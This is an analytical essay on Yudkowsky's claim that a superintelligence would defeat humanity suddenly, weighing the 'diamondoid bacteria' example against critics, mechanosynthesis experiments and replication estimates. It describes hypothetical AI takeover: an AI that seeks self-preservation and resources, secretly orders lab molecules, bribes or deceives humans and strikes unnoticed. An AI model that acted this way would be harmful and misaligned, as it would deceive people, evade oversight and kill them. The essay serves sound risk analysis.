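# Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity suddenly

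## What did Yudkowsky claim, and what is the nanotechnology example meant to prove?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He writes mainly about two kinds of AI that do not yet exist as he describes them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including science and strategy.

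In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points on why he expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In the second point he wrote that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI would look at least as deadly as a scenario in which everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". As an example, he described an AI that secretly builds a swarm of self-copying machines the size of bacteria and sets them to strike on a timer. Humanity would lose suddenly and completely, with no visible struggle beforehand.

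The argument begins with misalignment, which means that an AI's goals differ from those its makers intended. Yudkowsky takes two theses about such systems for granted. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that great intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a very capable AI need not be kind. Caplan (2016), an economist who replied to Yudkowsky on a blog, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for many of the same means. In *Instrumental Convergence* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares give survival as an example. An AI with no instinct for self-preservation would still try to survive, because otherwise its goals would probably go unachieved. It would also want more computers and raw material. On this account,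 an AI would have reason to kill people even if it did not hate them. They could switch it off, and they are "made of atoms that it can use for something else", as Yudkowsky told the science journalist John Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

### Lethality 2, step by step

Yudkowsky calls his numbered points lethalities. Lethality 2 opens with the premise that a mind with enough cognitive power, given any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", would have little trouble gaining overwhelming capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. The channel can be any link that lets the mind send a fair amount of information into the world and have effects there. An internet connection would be enough, and elsewhere in the list Yudkowsky says the same of two-way contact with humans. Independence from human infrastructure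 matters because AI today depends on power stations, chip factories and data centers that people operate. An AI that killed its operators while it still needed them would soon stop running, so the premise has to include some way of replacing them.

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI gets onto the internet and emails a commercial laboratory to order custom biological molecules. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to combine them. The mixture assembles itself into a crude molecular-scale factory, which builds better machinery. That machinery then produces "diamondoid bacteria". (To a chemist, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons; proponents of nanotechnology use the word for any very stiff, strongly bonded material.) These machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's bloodstreams, hide,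 and attack at the same time.

Yudkowsky also mocks earlier critics, who used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. He writes that he hears this objection less since AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. The mockery is only partly fair, because AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a given protein, while the AI in the scenario has to design new proteins that work together as a machine.

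Yudkowsky writes the sentence about everyone falling over dead only after this. He uses that scenario as a minimum for comparison, saying that losing would be "at least as deadly." He does not predict that everyone will literally die within one second, or commit himself to bacteria-sized machines as the cause.

Lethality 3 depends on this. Yudkowsky argues that alignment, giving an AI goals that are safe for people, has to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that would kill everybody if its goals were wrong. Engineers can learn a great deal from weaker systems because people survive their failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a fatal one. He gives five examples of systems dangerous enough to count: one that has permission to build a nanosystem, one that gets onto the internet without permission and pays a human to put the ingredients together,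 one that hacks enough computers to build something smarter than itself, one that manipulates the people it talks to, and one that improves itself until it can do one of these things.

Yudkowsky thinks people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also sets a low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that performed some world-changing engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

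Strictly, lethality 3 requires only that the loss be permanent. A slow loss of control that people could watch but never reverse would also leave no chance to try again. But a slow loss would probably produce smaller failures along the way, which engineers could study. They would get no such practice if the defeat were sudden, so whether it is sudden matters to the rest of Yudkowsky's list.

### How the example changed between 2008 and 2025

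Yudkowsky (2008) described the scenario long before the list, in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. There too the AI solves protein folding and emails its orders to laboratories. He imagined a turnaround of about a week once the AI could solve the folding problem, and warned readers that by the time they finished thinking they should act, they would already have lost.

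A version from about 2013 goes through the same stages but ends with the superintelligence gaining power, and does not describe an attack. The superintelligence looks for the fastest route to power in the physical world and finds molecular nanotechnology, which means machines and factories built with atomic precision that can make many products, including copies of themselves. It then no longer needs to earn money or buy anything, because it can arrange atoms as it likes.

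The attack does appear in the interview with Horgan, which also predates the 2022 list. Yudkowsky imagined children saved by malaria nets growing up "only to be killed by nanomachines in their sleep". He immediately warned about vivid detail and said he did not know what the final hours would be like or whether nanomachines would be involved. He gave this caveat years before the criticism that made the example notorious, though critics sometimes treat his later statements that nanotechnology is only an example as a retreat.

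That criticism came mostly from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal traced the phrase to a September 2021 Twitter post by Yudkowsky and found no use of it in the scientific literature. Yudkowsky commented in November 2023 that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria. He said the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond lattices by mechanosynthesis, the mechanical placement of reactive atoms or molecules in chosen positions.

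The physicist titotal objected to the new wording in a second post, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about "covalently bonded equivalents of biology"* (2023), because the molecules of ordinary bacteria are already full of covalent bonds. Yudkowsky replied that molecular systems much stronger than biology are possible, and that this sets a lower bound on how an uncaring intelligence could kill people. He wrote that this lower bound looks like an attack by micron-sized robots, which looks like everyone dying in the same second.

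In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement to their book. They still think a superintelligence would most likely find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, after which "humanity just loses". But they add that this guess "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book", and they kept general-purpose nanotechnology out of the book's takeover story.

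### Three claims in one scenario

Much of the disagreement over diamondoid bacteria comes from treating the scenario as a single claim when it contains at least three. The first is that such machines are physically possible and a superintelligence could work out how to make them. The second is that the AI could get from the idea to the finished weapon before anyone noticed or could respond. The third is that everyone would die.

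Any of these can fail while the others hold. The machines might be possible but take decades of laboratory work. An AI might build them quickly, but people might notice and fight back. Or it might keep its plan secret until it strikes, but still miss some people. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a timed strike could kill "almost every human", with an exception for somebody who had spent the previous month on a submarine.

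titotal's post is mainly about reachability. Near the end it turns to secrecy, with a guess that people would have "a very good chance of detecting and stopping" an AI that tried. A forum user called kokotajlod objected in the comments that slow progress by human scientists answers the wrong question. Whether a diamondoid factory is possible in principle is one matter. Whether a million superintelligences could build some such factory within a few years is another, and that was the situation kokotajlod expected people to face.

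Yudkowsky himself told Horgan that the probability of A and B both happening can never exceed the probability of A alone, even though added details often make a story sound more plausible. The whole scenario can therefore be no more likely than the least likely of its three claims. This would be a strong objection if he meant the scenario as a forecast.

### The logic of a lower bound

Yudkowsky means the nanotechnology example as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. Nobody can list everything it would invent, just as a scientist in 1850 could not have listed most of the inventions of the next hundred years. But an analyst can look for one method that known physics allows and ask what it would do. If that method is enough to kill everyone, and a superintelligence could find it and carry it out, then the superintelligence has at least one way to win. It would choose a different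 way only if that served its goals better. Whatever it ended up doing, Yudkowsky and Soares write, would be "at least that decisive".

They base the lower bound first on living things, since algae are already solar-powered factories, about a micron wide, that copy themselves in less than a day. They then raise it to the machines in Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), the standard technical work on molecular nanotechnology, whose calculations they call deliberately conservative. A superintelligence would presumably do better than Drexler could on paper in 1992.

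In the comments under titotal's post, kokotajlod reasoned this way, putting the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50% and the chance that it would consist of diamondoid at about 5%, and calling both numbers wild guesses. Someone with those estimates can reject the diamondoid scenario entirely and hardly change their view of the danger.

The nanotechnology example gives a lower bound on what technology physics permits. It tells us what an actual AI could do only if that AI could develop the technology in time, which the example doesn't establish. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because they think the problem is mostly one of thinking and don't expect the testing to take long.

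The argument also supports a sudden victory less well than it supports victory itself. An AI choosing the plan best suited to its goals would consider the resources it needed and its own safety as well as speed. It might prefer a slow plan that kept it secure throughout, even if people could see part of what was happening. A lower bound on how decisively an AI could win therefore doesn't determine how quickly or invisibly it would win.

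### If the example fails, should confidence fall?

The physicist's first article appeared on two forums. On one, a reader remarked that diamondoid was unnecessary because highly engineered bacteria would be enough. Another reader objected to the switch with an analogy. Alice warns ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert in thermodynamics and steel, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice replies that the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The objector allowed that Alice could still be right, but said listeners should notice that the mechanism has changed and believe her somewhat less.

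A defender of Yudkowsky answered that the story left out the real theory. Alice had been predicting sabotage all along, and exploding boilers were just one answer she gave to people who kept asking how anybody could sabotage a ship. The objector replied that if Alice always says a lone saboteur would blow up the boilers, then learning that he can't is at least some evidence that the ship is safer than she thinks. The defender recast the saboteur as MacGyver, the television hero who improvises his way out of everything, and said that the boilers were not "a load-bearing part of the argument" and that a 56.4% estimate of the ship sinking would still be 56.4% after Bob's report.

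The objector then asked everyone to imagine that the people who fear MacGyver choose the ten clearest ways he could sink the ship. If all ten turned out not to work, it would be strange to stay just as worried. And if ten failures should reduce the worry, one failure should presumably reduce it by a smaller amount.

Invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Say an AI has three independent routes to defeating humanity, which would work with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that all of them fail:

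1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.72

If the most promising route turns out to be impossible, the figure drops sharply, to 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44, and the objector is right about a case like this one. But if the AI has the same leading route plus twelve others at 0.2 each, losing the leading route lowers the total only from about 0.97 to 0.93, which is close to the defender's position. So much of the dispute is about how many other routes there are, which nobody knows.

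The assumption of independence matters as well. If nanotechnology fails because experiments are slow and people notice large purchases of equipment, the same obstacles would hinder many other plans. If they also halved the two remaining chances in the example with three routes, to 0.15 and 0.1, the total chance would drop to about 0.24. A problem peculiar to the chemistry of diamond should therefore weaken Yudkowsky's case much less than a general limit on how fast an AI can do laboratory science.

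Yudkowsky's defenders reply that his conclusion never rested on a list of routes, so arithmetic about those routes can't refute it. kokotajlod called the failure of Yudkowsky's first guess "very little evidence". People in the 19th century could not have said correctly how to build the inventions of the 20th, but some of them could have predicted that heavier-than-air flight would come. In the thread about the ship, a commenter suggested chess as a better comparison. Someone predicts the ten moves by which a stronger player will win from a certain position, tries them out, and loses. This should hardly lower anyone's estimate of the stronger player's chances if that player has a long record of winning. But that confidence comes from the record, and no superintelligence has a record of defeating civilizations.

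Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that the lower bounds from nanotechnology are "sufficient to carry the point". He didn't say they were necessary, so his claim could still be true if the nanotechnology example failed. But nanotechnology is the only concrete mechanism he offers in lethality 2. Without it, readers are left with the general premise that a powerful enough mind will find a way to defeat humanity, which is much harder to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint from the other side of the debate in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say they want to engage with critics who think their work will destroy the world, but find "no standard argument to respond to".

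If the nanotechnology example fails, it therefore seems right to lose some confidence in Yudkowsky's claims, but not equally in all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even in a world without such technology, and their reasons don't depend on the example. The scenario in which everyone dies in the same second depends on it more. In his reply to the physicist's second post, Yudkowsky based that scenario directly on the micron-sized robots, and without them it needs another mechanism that is just as fast and just as hard to see.

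## Could machines like "diamondoid bacteria" be built at all?

Living cells such as algae are the best evidence that machines like these could exist. All cells contain ribosomes, molecular machines that link amino acids into proteins in the order a strand of genetic material specifies. With different instructions, the same ribosome makes a different protein, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a 3D printer. Proteins can also assemble other materials, including bone and wood. The physicist titotal thinks it's an exaggeration to call ribosomes general assemblers, because they only join amino acids. But solar-powered, self-copying factories the size of bacteria clearly don't break any law of physics.

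The harder question is whether anyone could build something that outdoes biology. Yudkowsky and Soares think so, because evolution can reach only some of the possible designs. Suppose an improvement requires five genes at once, and each is present in 10% of a population. Only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, so the improvement will almost never spread, however useful it is. Evolution also can't scrap a design and start again. The nerve to a giraffe's larynx runs down the neck, around the aorta and back up, a route of about fifteen feet, because giraffes inherited the route from fish, in which it was short. An engineer could move the nerve. These limits are a good reason to expect that better designs than evolution's exist, but they don't show what those designs are, and titotal points out that evolution has been testing designs across a whole planet for more than three billion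 years.

### What *Nanosystems* calculates

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology in the 1980s, worked out in *Nanosystems* what machines could do if their builders controlled the position of every atom. The builders would use mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would press each molecule into place so that it bonds only there. Chemists normally mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random until the right ones react.

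*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists the performance Drexler proposed. Each device would position molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometer and perform over a million operations a second, and factories would assemble a one-kilogram object in under three hours. One proposed part, a planetary gear, has only about 3,500 atoms, fewer than a molecule of hemoglobin. In 1998 Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology theorist, calculated that an artificial red blood cell, built as a micron-wide pressure vessel of diamond or corundum, could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells.

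All of these calculations concern finished machines. To make the first ones, Drexler proposed starting with soft materials. Engineers would design proteins or DNA that assemble themselves into a crude molecular printer that works in water. That printer would be too floppy to place small molecules exactly, but it could build stiffer tools, which could build even stiffer ones. GiveWell's interviewees disagreed about this route. Richard Jones, a physicist, favored starting with soft materials but doubted that they would ever lead to hard machines.

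Drexler also told GiveWell that his analysis of factories is more certain than his earlier analysis of small, mobile assemblers. Yudkowsky's bacteria look more like the assemblers, so *Nanosystems* supports them less directly than it supports a desktop factory.

Scientific bodies have not settled whether such machines are possible. A US National Academy of Sciences report identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that the speed, error rates and range of reactions of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, though its report gave the subject only a couple of pages.

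### The dispute over "static cling"

Yudkowsky argues that machines better than biology should be possible because something like static cling holds proteins together, while designed machines could use covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. He has told audiences this for more than fifteen years, and titotal's second post is about this claim.

Breaking a typical covalent bond takes hundreds of kilojoules per mole. Breaking a hydrogen bond takes about 10, and overcoming van der Waals forces, the closest thing to static cling, takes roughly 0.4 to 4. But as titotal points out, the chain of amino acids in a protein is covalent from end to end. Weaker forces matter when the chain folds, but even then hydrogen bonds hold much of the structure together, and covalent sulfur links help some proteins keep their shape.

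In the comments under *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky answered that a material is only as strong as its weakest link. If Scotch tape joins steel beams, the structure is only as strong as the tape. He admitted that bone doesn't fit this explanation well, because its ionic bonds are about as strong as the bonds in diamond. He attributed bone's weakness mainly to irregularities and fault lines.

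An organic chemist who checked titotal's post noted that weak bonds add up. A long strand pulled from a collagen fiber will snap before it comes out, because the many hydrogen bonds along its length are together stronger than a single covalent bond. Another commenter distinguished strength from toughness, the energy a material can absorb before it breaks. Ordinary diamond is very strong but brittle, and bone is tougher. A physicist in the same thread estimated that a well-designed carbon composite would beat bone, teeth and spider silk by less than a factor of ten, much less than the ratio between the bond energies suggests.

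Yudkowsky is right that flesh tends to fail where its bonds are weak, and that physics allows harder materials. But as titotal points out, biology is full of covalent bonds, and the phrase "static cling" makes the possible improvement sound much larger than it is. Weak bonds are also useful because an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction, can use them to hold a molecule loosely, help it react and release it. A tool that holds its cargo with a covalent bond has to break that bond to release it.

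### Does controlled chemistry need enzymes?

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, raised a related objection in a published exchange with Drexler. He argued that pushing a reactive atom toward its target is not enough, because the atoms around it also affect the reaction. Controlling them all, he said, would take "something very much like an enzyme", a fairly large, three-dimensional group of other atoms that brings the ingredients together and guides them. If so, a molecular factory would have many of the limits of biology.

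Drexler replied that Smalley had misunderstood him. Drexler's proposal was for rigid devices that would bind reactive molecules and guide them along fixed paths. It involved a limited range of materials, and he wasn't claiming that a machine could make any possible object. Nobody GiveWell interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether this would work.

In 2023 a blogger who writes about chemistry made a broader case against "grey goo", the old name for runaway self-copying nanomachines. The most serious objection is that neither a vacuum nor water would work inside the machine. Growing diamond takes carbon compounds so reactive that they need a high vacuum, but a cell-sized machine would leak whenever it took in material, and its dry parts would stick together. If the machine holds water instead, the parts can move, but it needs enzymes to control its reactions. Enzymes have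 to flex, and at room temperature they shake violently, so a rigid arm holding one couldn't place anything exactly. The blogger also asked how a machine with a diamond shell could grow and divide when no known process removes carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature.

One reader objected that this argument considers each problem separately and assumes it has only one solution. A machine might have a small dry compartment for the few steps that need one, supply it with electrical or mechanical power, and leave the rest to ordinary wet chemistry. The organic chemist who checked titotal's post also said that small, fully covalent catalysts can do an enzyme's job without changing shape much, though they are usually less active. These replies weaken the claim of impossibility, but neither describes a working machine. The blogger was also arguing against machines superior to all biological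 life, and a weapon could be deadly even if it grew more slowly than algae.

### Placing two carbon atoms

A design for even a single step in building diamond can be far from a working process. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build the kind of factory Drexler had described. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then assemble complex structures under program control, run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030.

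One of the project's papers describes a simulated tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a bare diamond surface. The tool consisted of diamondoid cages, with the carbon pair bonded to two germanium atoms at their corners. According to titotal's summary, lowering the tool lets the pair bond to the surface while still attached to the tool. This releases about 3 electronvolts (eV), a unit of energy suited to single chemical bonds, so it should happen easily.

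Lifting the tool away without the carbon pair is harder, because it means crossing an energy barrier of about 5 eV. The machine can supply that energy by pulling, but pulling doesn't determine which bonds break. The barrier is about 1 eV lower if the carbon pair comes back up with the tool, which undoes the placement. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed to leave the carbon behind in four runs out of five. A silicon version failed every time.

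A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool worked every time. titotal found it odd that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy arrangement, but admitted not knowing enough about how the method handles mechanical force. A reader suggested that the first paper had left out vibrational energy, which might make the tool more likely to work, but only an experiment could settle whether it does.

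Even tools that always worked could ruin each other in a factory. The first paper found that two loaded tools would fuse if their carbon pairs met, and that a carbon pair could tear hydrogen off a neighboring tool. A process for making diamond would therefore have to keep thousands of tools apart, reload them and detect errors, and a drawing of one successful placement doesn't show how to do any of this.

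### The experiments on diamond

The collaboration had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had written a detailed critique of Drexler's ideas during a 2004 debate and joined the project after corresponding with Freitas. The team gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface was extremely hard to image, and Moriarty told titotal that only one group had ever done it. Without an image, nobody could tell whether the carbon had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch, which was real mechanosynthesis but didn't deposit any atoms.

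titotal could find hardly any work on the subject after 2013 and in 2023 called the field "fairly dead". At the current pace, titotal guessed, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it ever arrived.

That guess depends heavily on why progress was slow. The Nanofactory Collaboration had much less money than it wanted, and Drexler blames disagreement over feasibility for holding back the field. Jones thinks progress was slow because the science is hard. A well-funded effort could move much faster than the record suggests if Drexler is right, but money would help less if Jones is.

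### Laboratory results since 2025

The field is active again. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has published a series of mechanosynthesis experiments with Freitas and Merkle among the authors. Its method reverses the usual arrangement of a scanning tunneling microscope, which maps a surface by moving a sharp tip over it and measuring a tiny electric current. Normally, researchers don't know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. In CBN's version, the moving part is a flat piece of silicon, and tall molecules standing on the surface below act as the tips. These molecules can react with the silicon and also produce images of it, so the team knows how the atoms are arranged on both sides.

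Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues introduced the method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). They removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, using mechanical motion alone with no voltage.

Five months later the company placed carbon, which the Nanofactory Collaboration never managed to do, but on silicon rather than diamond. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built around adamantane, the simplest diamondoid, with a germanium atom in its cage that held a pair of carbon atoms. The team removed two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon surface, moved the carbon into the gap and pulled the tool away. The carbon stayed in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts. The team also arranged 18 carbon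 atoms in an X and made four-carbon chains by adding carbon to pairs already on the surface.

As in the diamond simulation, the tool in these experiments could pull away with its carbon still attached. The team calculated that the bond between germanium and carbon was slightly stronger than the new bond between carbon and silicon (5.20 eV against 5.14), which suggests that the carbon should tend to stay on the tool. In the experiments, however, the germanium bond nearly always broke first.

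The surface mattered as much as the tool. When Blue, Morin and colleagues tried the same tool on bare silicon in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

These results count against a strict version of Smalley's objection, since a small, rigid molecule controlled the reaction without water or an enzyme. But they support his point that the surrounding atoms matter. The team also placed the carbon in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 kelvin, about −269°C. Inside a warm, wet human body, the same carbon would react with almost anything it touched.

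Reliability is another obstacle. Cowie and colleagues needed four placements to make a pattern of eight carbon atoms. The success rates were 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the chance of getting all four right is about 70%. Drexler's gear would take about 1,750 placements if it were made entirely of carbon pairs. An even chance of building it without a mistake would require a tool that fails only about once in 2,500 attempts. The tool Cowie and colleagues used failed about once in 15 attempts at the simplest of the four steps. Correcting errors during construction would help, and Blue and colleagues have removed stray silicon atoms after a mistake, but a factory would have to do this automatically and very quickly.

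All three papers come from one company with a commercial interest in the method. Other groups are doing related work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules, which suggests AI could speed up this kind of work. *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026) reports on a company that one of titotal's readers had named as a possible entrant to the field, but it makes micro-machines, which are far larger than Drexler's molecular parts. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) says a complete nanofactory is still "a long-term goal".

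### Permitted by physics, or known to be buildable?

No known law of physics rules out diamondoid bacteria. But to know that they could be built, we would need a working series of steps that starts from existing tools. The Ottawa experiments have demonstrated a few of those steps for small patterns on silicon.

The largest gap is in self-replication. Algae make all their own parts, but using soft proteins in water. The Ottawa tools place atoms precisely, but chemists have to make the tools, and a large, very cold microscope has to move them into position. A diamondoid bacterium would have to build its own hard parts and new tools out of air at ordinary temperatures, and nobody has shown that one machine can do all of this.

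Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers usually find a way when physics allows something and any method will do. They compare the failed designs for nanomachines to the unworkable flying machines of the seventeenth century, whose failure didn't mean airplanes were impossible. This is a fair reason to doubt claims that diamondoid bacteria can never exist. But the Wright brothers didn't fly until 1903, so the same example shows that people can know something is possible and still need centuries to build it.

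## Could a superintelligence build them quickly and unnoticed?

If diamondoid bacteria are possible, how quickly a superintelligence could make them depends mostly on how long it takes to build the first working machine, because that machine would build the next one. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that replicators of Drexler's kind could double in number every hour. At that rate, one machine would become 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, after 40 hours.

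A slower replicator would add little to the total time. Many algae double in 10 to 20 hours, and at 15 hours per doubling the first trillion would take 25 days, whereas titotal guessed that people would need 60 years or more to develop the technology.

### How fast replicators could spread

Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) contains the most detailed estimate of how quickly runaway replicators could consume the living world. In a scenario Freitas calls "gray dust", the machines float in the air, run on sunlight and build copies of themselves almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

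Such a machine is limited by how fast it can collect carbon dioxide and how much sunlight falls on it. Both limits favor small machines, but ultraviolet light would soon destroy a very small one, so Freitas added a graphite shield. His smallest durable design has a radius of 275 nanometers, and about 99% of its mass is shielding. It copies itself in about 46 minutes. The descendants of one machine would block out the sun in 2.0 days. They would dim sunlight by 1%, enough for instruments to detect, only about three and a half hours before the sky went dark.

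The two-day figure leaves out the time the machines need to travel. An average wind would take about 30 days to spread them over the Earth from a single release site, or three days from a hundred well-spaced sites. Growth would also slow once the machines began to shade each other, and using up the rest of the carbon in the air would take another 72 days. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Freitas for machines that would darken the sky within three days and also eat every living thing, but Freitas's two-day calculation covers only the sky. He thought waste heat was the main limit on machines that eat living things. They would need about 20 months to finish without warming the planet by more than 4°C, and faster ones would be easier to detect.

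Freitas took his numbers as the fastest that replicators could spread, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in a footnote that one of his assumptions was too cautious for that. He had borrowed from *Nanosystems* the assumption that a single radiation strike disables a machine. Drexler assumed this to be cautious, since a design that works under harsh conditions should also work under mild ones. In a calculation of top speed, it means adding a shield that makes the machines heavier and slower than they need to be. Without the shield, Freitas's own formulas would give a copying time of about ten minutes and a dark sky in about 11 hours. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call his result a middling estimate. They write that the true limit for consuming the biosphere might be three hours or thirty days, but is "almost surely not three years".

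A timed strike would need far fewer machines than a blackout. Freitas thought that improved dust monitors might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of the blackout quantity. At that level, each cubic meter of air would hold about five, so nearly everyone would breathe some in within a day. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could give early warning in every scenario he examined, but he assumed defenders who knew what to look for and had nanotechnology of their own. If nobody is looking, secrecy is much easier to keep once the first replicator exists.

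### Could the first one work on the first attempt?

In *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, a forum user called dankrad accepts for the sake of argument that such machines can exist, but disputes that molecules ordered by email could work on the first attempt. A superintelligence could learn much more than people from the same data, but it can't learn from data that nobody has collected. Somebody would have to measure how the new molecular parts behave, build prototypes and find out how each one failed. Dankrad argues that, for now, this takes first-rate laboratories and the people who run them.

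dankrad considers several ways around this. Engineers can often design a circuit board that works the first time, but they use chips whose behavior is already well known, and nobody has a catalog of nanomachine parts. An AI might simulate everything instead. The equations are known, but solving them exactly for a large system is far too expensive, so scientists use approximations that they check against experiments. Starting from living bacteria would give the AI self-copying for free, but it would still have to make the cells communicate and run software, which is a large research project too. And if the AI hid its work inside harmless-looking experiments, those experiments would probably not produce the very specific measurements it needed.

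dankrad also thinks that trying even 10,000 designs in parallel would fail. Physicists had to build accelerators to learn how particles behave at high energies, because they couldn't have learned this from random noise in other measurements. dankrad concludes that an AI might well build nanobots eventually, but that people who wanted to delay this could probably do so by years.

Yudkowsky heard a similar objection in a forum discussion of a post by Drexler. A commenter doubted that even a superintelligence could combine published results about the nanoscale well enough to skip the research, because they come from different laboratories with different equipment and technicians. Like Sherlock Holmes, the superintelligence might list every explanation that fits the clues without knowing which one was true.

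titotal's objection is more about time. Good quantum-chemistry simulations can take days or weeks, even on a supercomputer. A program learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but laboratory workers have to order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. Robots might do all this faster, but someone would have to build the robots first, without help from nanotechnology. A reader replied that weeks or even months aren't long for a patient AI that nobody has noticed. titotal was also looking only about a decade ahead and assuming no sudden leap to superintelligence, so these points apply less well to the AI Yudkowsky has in mind.

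Yudkowsky answered dankrad that in 2008 the same style of argument would have ruled out predicting how proteins fold. At the time he had assumed only that a superintelligence could find a few special proteins that fold predictably. AlphaFold 2 later did something harder by predicting the structures of natural proteins in general. Its success is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what computers will never calculate. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of structures that scientists had measured over decades. Nobody has such a collection for diamondoid machine parts, and this lack of data is dankrad's main objection.

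Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that engineers achieve a lot without complete knowledge. As Drexler has written, people built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses, and engineers still make structures stronger than they expect to need. Nobody can predict the swirls of water inside a pipe, but the water still comes out of the faucet. The commenter argued that an AI that made very few reasoning errors could go further before checking its work, and that its first device could carry out experiments and adjust itself. dankrad replied that engineers usually discover such reliable designs by experimenting, as they did with the transistor.

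A third reader thought the AI would need computationally demanding simulations only for the basic parts, which it could then treat as finished components, as circuit designers do with transistors. This would save a lot of computing, but the simulations of the parts would have to be right, and the Ottawa team's calculated bond energies slightly favored the wrong result.

### The part that faster thinking doesn't speed up

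Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence would sometimes have to wait for results. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the store and back and one hour spent picking out items. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the travel to 0.2 hours, but the whole trip would take 1.2 hours, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast. Even with instant travel, the trip would still take an hour.

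They expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement is about. If human scientists would need 27 years of thinking and 3 years of waiting for experiments to build the first replicator, an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about a day but still wait three years for the experiments. If it could also make the experiments go 100 times faster, the whole project would take about 12 days.

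dankrad and titotal assume that most of the experimental time would stay, at least until someone builds much better robots and laboratories. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a superintelligence would treat the waiting as one more problem to solve. Sometimes it would notice that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many rough tests in parallel, or combine several tests into one and untangle the complicated results afterward. It could order a single organism that makes many compounds, which would save ordering each compound separately. Or it could take its ten best guesses about an unknown and design a device that works whichever is true.

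People already do some of this when experiments are expensive. Software engineers release programs that don't quite work and then fix them. Engineers who build space probes can't do that, so they spend much longer getting the design right and include general-purpose instruments that they can control from Earth.

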